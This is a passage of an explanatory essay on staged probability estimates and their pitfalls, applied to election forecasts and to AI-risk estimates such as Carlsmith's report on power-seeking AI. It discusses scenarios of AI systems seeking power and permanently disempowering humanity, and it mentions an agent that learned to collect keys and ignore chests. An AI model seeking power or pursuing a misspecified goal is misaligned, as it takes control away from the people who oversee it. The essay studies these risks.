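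People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky thought this had mattered little in Silver's case, although Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to get through the last stage separately. In other cases it can matter a great deal. If a chain of steps has a 5% chance of being completed, and the outcome it leads to has a 10% chance of happening anyway when the chain breaks, the outcome's total probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. The 10% corresponds to the fallback in the formula for flawed arguments.

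Finally, people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If twenty steps each have a 99% chance, given the ones before, the probability that all twenty happen is 82%. Someone who cautiously gives each step 90% would get 12%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding more steps, even if the listener supplies all the numbers.

Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this error, because they have learned to be suspicious of anyone who says 90%. But a 2% forecast is also very confident, since it implies a 98% chance that the event won't happen. A person who is too modest to claim 98% confidence in any one step can, without noticing, end up 98% confident that the whole chain won't happen.

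### A cause that the steps share

Failing to condition causes the largest errors when one unknown fact affects every step. Suppose a forecaster considers two cases equally likely. In one, each of six steps has a 90% chance, and in the other, each has a 10% chance. The steps are independent within each case. She therefore gives each step a 50% chance when she considers it on its own.

| Step | Chance if all earlier steps happened | All steps so far, multiplying by 50% each time | All steps so far, true probability |
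|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 89% | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 90% | 1.6% | 26.6% |

The first success is nine times as likely in a favourable world as in an unfavourable one, so after seeing it she should be 90% sure she lives in a favourable world. The second step then has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After four successes she can be almost certain, and the fifth step has a chance of about 90%. The true probability of all six is about 27%, or 0.5 × 0.9⁶ plus a negligible amount from the unfavourable worlds. That is 17 times the naive answer, even though she judged each step correctly on its own.

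Silver's stages probably shared a cause of this kind, which was how far Trump's support could grow. In a July 2015 article that Gizmodo quotes, Silver wrote that a candidate could lead a field of 16 with 15% or 20% of the vote even if all the other voters hated him. He expected Trump's support to fade or level off, so that rivals would overtake him as the field shrank. Silver recalls that populist candidates in 2012 had surged in the polls and then collapsed under scrutiny. If Trump's support could not grow much, he would struggle at almost every later stage; otherwise, he would do well at most of them.

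A similar problem arose in the 2016 general election. Quanta Magazine (2016) attributed Trump's surprise win to an undetected polling error that understated his support in key states by two to six percentage points. Suppose a candidate needs three states and has a 20% chance in each. His chance of winning all three is 0.8% if the states are independent, but 20% if a single polling error would give him all three or none. Silver, who had missed a shared cause in 2015, was better prepared for one in this election because his model expressed more uncertainty than its competitors did.

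Engineers call the equivalent problem a common-mode failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The cables that controlled them ran too close together, and one fire damaged all five systems. Someone who multiplied five small chances of failure would have thought this practically impossible.

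Taking earlier successes into account can lower the probability of a later step as well as raise it. Trump's early victories, for example, might have frightened his rivals into uniting behind one opponent, which would have made the later stages harder than they looked at the start. Estimating a conditional probability therefore means working out what the earlier successes would reveal or change.

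### How people judge chains

Psychologists have found that people who judge a chain of events as a whole tend to overestimate its probability. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets on a single event and bets on a series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the bets. One paid if a person drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if she drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the bet on seven draws, though it pays off only 48% of the time and the single draw pays off 50% of the time.

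People made the opposite mistake with a third bet, which paid if at least one of seven draws was red from a bag that was 10% red. This bet wins 52% of the time, but most people preferred the single draw at 50%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed both mistakes to people starting from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and not moving far enough from it. They expected the same habit to make planners too optimistic, because a plan needs every step to work. They also expected it to make people underestimate the risk in a complex system such as a reactor, which can fail if any essential part does.

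Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether experience reduces these errors. They let 29 students learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching samples, then asked for the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. The students' answers averaged 18 percentage points too high. After a second round of samples, they ranked the combinations better, but their answers were still 17 points too high. In a further experiment, memory aids that displayed the separate probabilities reduced the error. Most participants seemed to take a weighted average of the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. If the lower one gets 80% of the weight, chances of 50% and 80% combine to 56%, but the correct answer is 40%.

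These findings support writing down the steps and multiplying their probabilities. But the people in Bar-Hillel's study knew the chance of each draw, and the students in Nilsson and colleagues' study had seen samples of the marbles. Yudkowsky's complaint is about forecasters who multiply correctly but have to guess the probability of each step.

The evidence on how well people estimate the probability of each step is mixed. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99%, they were right only 73% of the time. If someone assigns 99% to each of six steps, the product is 94%, but if the actual probability of each step is 73%, it is only 15%. Overconfidence at each step can therefore make an event look much too likely.

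Tversky and Kahneman report that how a question is asked can reverse the bias. They asked one group to name values that quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing had only a 10% chance of falling below, or of exceeding. The true figures fell beyond those limits 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. Another group saw the first group's typical values and gave the odds that each lay above or below the truth. If neither group had been biased, the odds would have been 9 to 1, but the typical answer was 3 to 1. This group was slightly too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. People making a staged estimate do the same kind of task as the second group, because they are given an event and judge how likely it is. The result therefore lends some support to Yudkowsky's claim about middling answers, though distances and causes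 of death are very different from the stages of a political campaign or a catastrophe.

### What people leave off a list

Someone who breaks an event into parts also has to decide which parts to list, and people take too little account of whatever is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The 93 people who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to other problems. Another 29 people saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They attributed 14% of failures to other problems, although consistency with the first group required 46.8%.

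Mechanics with about 15 years' experience also underestimated the omitted problems. Those who saw the shortened tree assigned 21.5% to other problems, but they needed to assign 44.1% to be consistent with colleagues who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics restored about 40% of the missing share and ordinary people only about 16%.

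Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. People assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and they usually judge an event more likely when its description is unpacked into specific possibilities than when it covers the same possibilities in general terms. Unpacking the alternatives lowers the event's judged probability.

Doctors also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when more of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list with three more diagnoses added. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total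 of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% with the short list to 16% with the long one.

In another experiment, 52 physicians each estimated the chance of one outcome for a patient who had just had a heart attack: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living between one and ten years, or living longer. Their average estimates added up to 164%. But when medical students considered only survival or death in hospital, with half of them judging each, their averages added up to 99%. So people overestimate a possibility when a question names it and lumps several others together, rather than exaggerating whatever they are asked about.

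Describing an event as a detailed chain of steps could make it seem more likely. But listing the steps so that the reader considers how each might fail unpacks the alternatives, and makes the event seem less likely. The same six stages could raise or lower a listener's credence in Trump's nomination, depending on whether someone presented them as the story of a victory or as six chances to lose. These experiments show that an estimate can depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities. They don't show that longer lists always give worse answers, since a short list can leave out real dangers, as the fault tree did.

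### Kaufman's defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's most extreme example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed many ways this could fail and multiplied the chances of avoiding each. He answered the charges one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016).

Kaufman replied that the figures were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. For example, the chance that a cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He also argued that if technology could simulate a frozen person's brain, computers would probably be cheap, so the cost of running the simulation wasn't a big risk. He saw no serious alternative to simulation, since he gave physical revival of the body a chance of less than 0.1%. He wanted cryonics to work,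 and before starting he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up, so he wasn't looking for a reason to say no.

He conceded part of the complaint about middling figures. The first version of the model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and a later version corrected this. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and take in what they would imply, and thought people should take staged predictions less seriously for that reason. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that if cryonic freezing and storage all went well, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also reduce most of the later dangers. With about thirty probabilities to adjust, even a careful person would probably miss some of these effects.

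Kaufman defends the method in general, arguing that splitting a question into steps makes people think about each one and guards against planners' optimism. Businesses routinely use it to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will visit a site and then buy something. In a Facebook discussion of Kaufman's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

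The example from business works partly because a company can measure what share of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay, and that share is already a conditional probability. Nobody has such data for cryonics, or for anything else that has never happened. Still, Kaufman's reply shows why "multiple-stage fallacy" is a risky name. The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a mistake in itself. A critic who uses the name has to say which step's probability is too low, or which route the list leaves out. Otherwise she is dismissing the estimate just because it multiplies several probabilities. Yudkowsky made specific objections of this kind to Silver's forecast, but did much less of this for Kaufman's.

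### Too many routes to disaster

The method can exaggerate a danger just as easily when someone lists many separate ways disaster could happen, gives each a small probability and adds them up. Scott Alexander's forty ways for humanity to die out, at 1% each, total 40%. If the right figure for each were 0.1%, the sum would be 4%, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1% and 0.1%. Unpacking makes the exaggeration worse, because every disaster a speaker names becomes more vivid than the uneventful futures she doesn't describe.

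This is the multiple-stage fallacy applied to safety. A list of ten routes to disaster is also a chain of ten steps to survival, because humanity has to avoid every one. If each step is given a cautious 90% chance of success, the chance of survival is about 35%. If the right figure for each step is 99%, the chance of survival is about 90%.

Shared causes distort this total too. If each of the six steps in the example were instead a separate disaster, any one of which would be enough, treating them as independent would give a 98% chance that at least one happens. The true figure is 73%, because several disasters tend to occur together in the half of worlds that favoured the steps, and more often than not none occurs in the other half. Skill at prevention could be one such shared cause, since people who know how to prevent one disaster may be good at preventing the rest.

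A long list of routes to disaster can still be right. Bar-Hillel's subjects underestimated the chance of drawing at least one red marble, and people who saw a shortened fault tree underestimated the likelihood of the causes it left out. The strength of the list depends on whether the person who made it can defend each probability, given that the other disasters on it have not happened.

### Checking a staged estimate

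A reader can check such an estimate by imagining that the first half of the steps have already happened and considering the most likely reason why. She can then multiply the probabilities of the remaining steps and ask whether she would bet at those odds. In Silver's case, she would have had to accept a 25% chance for a candidate who had just beaten most of his rivals. If the result now seems absurd, the later steps need new probabilities, and the earlier ones may too.

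She can also check her estimates by changing the number of steps. If she splits a step that has a 50% chance into two equally likely ones, each should get about 71%, and if she splits it into four, each should get about 84%. If she would still give each part 50%, her overall estimate depends on how many steps she lists. She can also join two neighbouring steps and judge them as one, although Bar-Hillel's results suggest that the combined figure may be too high.

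A useful check on each step is how likely the outcome would be if that step failed. If that probability is well above zero, the step isn't necessary, and the estimate has left out a way the outcome could happen without it.

Another check is to apply the same method to every possible outcome. If a forecaster had given each of the 16 Republican candidates a 50% chance at each of six stages, their chances of winning would have added up to 25%, though one of them was almost certain to win. Someone estimating the risk of a disaster can likewise multiply the probabilities of the steps needed to avoid it. If the steps to disaster give 2% and the steps to safety give 35%, the total is 37% instead of 100%, so at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

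Records of similar cases, where they exist, provide an estimate that doesn't depend on the steps. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams. If an engineer multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps and tells the town below a new dam that it has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking, the residents can fairly ask why it would be more than 3,000 times as safe as other new dams.

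## AI-risk estimates built by multiplying steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) contains the best-known estimate of AI risk made by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global risks. His estimate covers one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems and those systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

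### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith calls the systems in question APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and those plans draw on a fairly accurate picture of what power over people would gain them. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

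| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
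| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own judgment and his colleagues' forecasts, and he doesn't argue for it in the report. He expected strong incentives because many useful tasks seem to need planning and awareness of the wider world. He assigned most of the other 20% to the possibility that collections of specialised programs would do those tasks instead.

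He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers choose systems that score well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, so some systems will probably have bad objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and its owners can limit what it can do. Careful testing may also expose many problems before anyone uses the system.

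If the third premise is true, dangerous systems are tempting to use, and Carlsmith doubted that every company and government would resist. He still gave the fourth premise only 65%, because smaller accidents might prompt people to act in time. He gave the fifth premise 40%, because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the disempowerment of everyone. For the sixth, he defined an existential catastrophe loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation.

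Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. The total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high figures for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He knew of Yudkowsky's complaint about staged estimates, so he also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is a weak check because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent. He treated the total as a lower limit and would have added a percentage point or two for ways of reaching the same outcome when one of the premises is false. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

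### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the answers of those who agreed to publish, including two reviews added in 2022 and 2023. The table gives their figures, with the six that Soares listed in separate comments. A reviewer's overall answer need not equal the product of their probabilities for the steps. The last row gives the combined answer of a group of superforecasters, people selected for their accurate records on short-range questions, usually about politics or economics.

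| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Large damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
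| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
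| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The lowest answer is one in five million, and the highest is nearly four million times that. Most of the spread comes from the third premise, about alignment, and the fifth, about disempowerment. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, roughly two million times Thorstad's product. Their disagreement about alignment contributes a factor of 750 and their disagreement about disempowerment a factor of 190, while the other four premises together contribute only about 14. Without the two most sceptical reviewers, the spread is much smaller, and the first premise, that such systems will be possible by 2070, matters more. Kokotajlo's product is about 100 times Garfinkel's, and the first premise contributes a factor of 2.6 to that difference.

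The separate figures also show disagreements that the totals hide. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both answered 2%. Wallace doubted that people would build APS systems by 2070 but thought that dangerous ones would almost certainly do great damage. The anonymous reviewer expected the systems to arrive and expected people to correct their faults before the systems did much damage. If APS systems do arrive and neither reviewer changes any other figure, Wallace's product rises from 1.7% to 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's from 2.3% to only 2.5%. The first premise is therefore a crux for Wallace, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change his credence in the catastrophe, but not for the anonymous reviewer. AI systems have since produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, so the answers of 10% to 30% on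 the first premise now look too low.

### Objections from opposite sides

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that multiplying the probabilities of several steps pushes the estimate down. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so six steps lead to about 1.6% and three steps to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those numbers, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit.

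Soares also thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a chain of successes. He suggests that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and researchers who work on alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland similarly wanted the report to include more discussion of what success would require.

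Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Dividing that prediction into steps is a good way to show how unlikely it is. He also objected that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, since researchers who were not especially competent might still solve an easy problem. This is a fair objection to the 22.5% figure, which counts every such case as a disaster. But he granted that a shared cause could make the later steps more likely once the earlier ones had happened, so he was considering revising his figure for the fifth premise.

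The number of steps can explain little of the gap between 5% and 77%, because Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. On the three-step version, his figure for alignment was 2.7 times Carlsmith's, and his figure for disempowerment was almost five times as high. Soares expected people to use plainly unsafe systems and to learn nothing from a disaster, as he thought they had learned little from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. They could argue about those examples without settling how many steps an estimate should have.

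*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) raises a related problem for the four-layer model in *AI Survival Stories*. If a person has no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relationships between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears.

David Thorstad, by contrast, thinks the estimate is far too high. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he objects to the premises, especially the third and fourth, rather than to the multiplication. Those two premises rely on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is often useful, but says this doesn't imply that an agent will pursue it at any cost. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on AI systems wanting power so much, and caring so little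 about anything else, that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it.

Thorstad grants that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, developers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it began collecting keys and ignoring chests. But he thinks such failures become rarer and milder as systems learn from more varied experience. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a modern system can understand an instruction's purpose, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable one would do if it could gain power.

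Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring.

Thorstad's criticism justifies a lower figure for the third premise, but not one as low as 0.1%, because showing that nobody has established a premise doesn't show that it is 99.9% likely to be false. If he had given both the third and the fifth premise 10%, his total would have been about 0.04%, or one in 2,300, roughly 2,000 times as high as his one in five million. Both risks are small, but a government might treat them very differently.

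### The superforecasters' two answers

Open Philanthropy funded a project in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's reasoning on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table shows the medians of those final answers.

They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him, but far more optimistic about the rest. Given the first three premises, Carlsmith thought an existential catastrophe about 25% likely, while their medians imply 0.5%. Part of this difference is about values. They gave a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considered largely an ethical question and put at 95%. With his figure for that premise, their overall estimate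 would still have been 0.5%, a tenth of his.

Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but when asked for the probability that all six premises were true, they gave a median of 1%. The difference fits Soares's complaint that multiplication makes answers too low. It does not prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the median for each question can come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match anyone's view. Good Judgment also asked whether each person's product differed from the probability they would have given directly, which is a better test of consistency.

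Their answer also depended on the question. They gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. That question covers an extra 130 years and doesn't require Carlsmith's exact steps, so the 6% can be consistent with the 1%. A single superforecaster estimate of AI risk can therefore mislead if it is quoted without its question. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because he didn't know how far to trust their record on such long-range questions.

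### Froolow's simulation

Carlsmith's method uses one number for each premise, although people are very unsure what the numbers should be. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry by Bates, who posts as Froolow, replaced each number with a range of opinions. Its survey asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of the six steps that assumed AGI would be invented and excluded deliberate misuse. The product of their average answers was 18.7%, and their average direct estimate of the overall probability was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

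The simulation picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. A single low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't offset it because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates presented the geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk.

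Bates took the method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no sign of aliens. The average number of alien civilisations is a poor guide to whether there are any. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that there were none.

The comparison fails for AI because the quantity that varies is already a probability. Suppose a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The geometric mean is 2%, but her credence in a catastrophe should be about 20%, the ordinary average. An insurer who priced the risk at 2% would expect to lose money. When the simulation picks the six answers independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the average answers. Apart from chance variation and small adjustments to the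 data, that is 18.7%. The simulation therefore gives no reason to lower the estimate from 18.7% to 1.6%. Some forecasters prefer a kind of geometric mean for combining the opinions of equally informed people, but that method combines each person's overall estimate and doesn't mix one person's answer about alignment with another's about disempowerment.

Averaging people's answers to each premise before multiplying can itself lower the final estimate, because someone who is pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about others. In the collected reviews, nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave figures for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's figures and then averaging the nine results gives about 11%, but averaging the figures for each premise first and then multiplying gives less than 6%.

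The simulation is more useful for showing what people should try to find out. Bates found that, roughly, most plausible views of AI put the risk very low and a few put it very high, rather than all putting it near 18.7%, and concluded that funders should spend more on learning whether our world is a dangerous one. The safe simulated worlds differed from the dangerous ones most in whether people could contain a misbehaving AI before it disempowered humanity. This was also the main difference between the self-described experts, who gave disempowerment 76% on average, and the whole group, which gave it 57%.

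### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used the method to forecast a technology instead of a catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered a contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a chance of roughly 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks for about what a human would cost, or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this transformative AGI and gave it a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043.

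| Step by 2043, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| They invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
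| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but answered two of Yudkowsky's criticisms. They said they had chosen general steps that any route to transformative AGI would need, and had estimated each later probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they expected a world with AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's, but also to face a higher risk of war.

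The order of the steps may still make the estimate count the danger of war twice. If people have massively expanded chip production by 2043, a war that would have stopped them has probably not happened, so the 70% for avoiding war makes sense only if the chip figure assumed peace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that a different order might make more sense in places, but didn't explore it. Correcting this would still leave a low estimate, because the first five steps alone multiply to only 1.1%.

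A shared cause may matter more, because the cost of running AGI and the number of chips it needs both depend on how much computation it takes to match a human brain. The forecast treats that amount as uncertain by several powers of ten. If running costs do fall below $25 an hour, AGI probably needs relatively little computation, which also makes the chips easier to supply. A reader has reason to check whether the 46% fully reflects this, and to consider whether expensive early AGI could speed up work on chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that it would speed up chip design much, because energy efficiency is near physical limits.

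The high bar also means that someone could accept the 0.4% and still expect dangerous AI before 2043. An AI wouldn't need to be cheaper than a human worker or have a robot body to design a lethal virus, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves pointed out about such one-off attacks. Dropping the steps about running costs, robots and chip production raises the product from 0.4% to 9%.

By December 2026, the clearest evidence concerned the first step. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the 60% estimate look low. However, a system that can prove theorems may still fall short of doing nearly all human work, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in Kapoor and colleagues' first open-ended research tests. The proof is weaker evidence on whether AI can learn practical skills faster than people do. The five steps about avoiding derailment can fail early, but nobody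 can confirm them until transformative AGI arrives or 2043 ends.

Even if the first two steps were now certain, the product would rise only to about 1.7%. A much higher estimate requires different figures for running costs, robots, chip production or the chance of derailment. Running costs are the best place to start, because raising that figure from 16% to 80% would multiply the result by five. Someone who finds 0.4% absurd but doesn't object to any of the figures should suspect that the steps overlap, or that she had an easier kind of AGI in mind.

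## Small probabilities of very large losses

Someone who has checked every step of an estimate may end up with a credence of 1%, or of one in a million. What she should do also depends on how much is at stake. If the possible loss is large enough, almost any probability can seem worth acting on, and some people distrust arguments about catastrophe for that reason. They suspect the speaker of using the size of the disaster to make up for a lack of evidence.

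### Expected value

The standard way to combine probabilities with stakes is to calculate an expected value. List the possible outcomes of a choice, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Under expected value theory, one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. A 1% chance of losing a house worth £300,000 is an expected loss of £3,000, so buying insurance for £1,000 has the higher expected value, even though the house will probably be fine. The theory sets no minimum probability, so even a very unlikely outcome can outweigh everything else if its value is large enough.

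### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. The arrows are a compact way of writing enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number is much larger still. He is almost certainly lying. But even if the chance that he is telling the truth were one in 10¹⁰⁰, the expected number of deaths would be unimaginably large, so paying him would maximize expected value. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI built to maximize expected value would pay.

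Assigning low probabilities to strange claims doesn't help much, because a short description can specify a gigantic number. One formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's prior for every extra binary digit needed to describe it, so twenty extra digits reduce it by a factor of about a million. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky explains that a hypothesis 332 binary digits long gets a prior of about one in 10¹⁰⁰. That is low enough to cancel an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, but not an offer to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, which takes hardly any longer to describe.

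In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance that he will. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal answers that such a large repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so the expected profit is 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ − 1, or 99 days. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

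Pascal seems to go wrong when he agrees to a single probability for every promise the mugger might make, instead of letting the probability fall as the offer rises, as he did earlier. Another reply, that paying the mugger might just as easily cause the disaster as prevent it, works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If paying makes the disaster even slightly less likely, that difference multiplied by the stakes is still enormous.

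### Putting a limit on value

Some philosophers and economists deny that value, or at least the weight it should get in decisions, can grow without limit. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, the mugger's promise would be worth at most one ten-billionth of a happy day, so he could keep his wallet.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe problems with putting a limit on value. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already close to the limit. One coin toss gives a person ten billion happy years if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The limit implies that she should choose the first toss, giving up a 50% chance of all those extra years to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.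 A limit on the total value of the world also makes the importance of helping people depend on events far away, so that ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter if life in distant galaxies had gone well enough.

Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad things can get especially hard to believe, because it encourages reckless gambles with people's lives. Suppose a billion deaths are 90% as bad as the worst possible loss. An 80% chance of killing all eight billion people would then be better than certainly killing one billion, even though the expected number of deaths would be 6.4 billion. But a limit set high enough to avoid this would still defeat the mugger's argument without making human extinction negligible.

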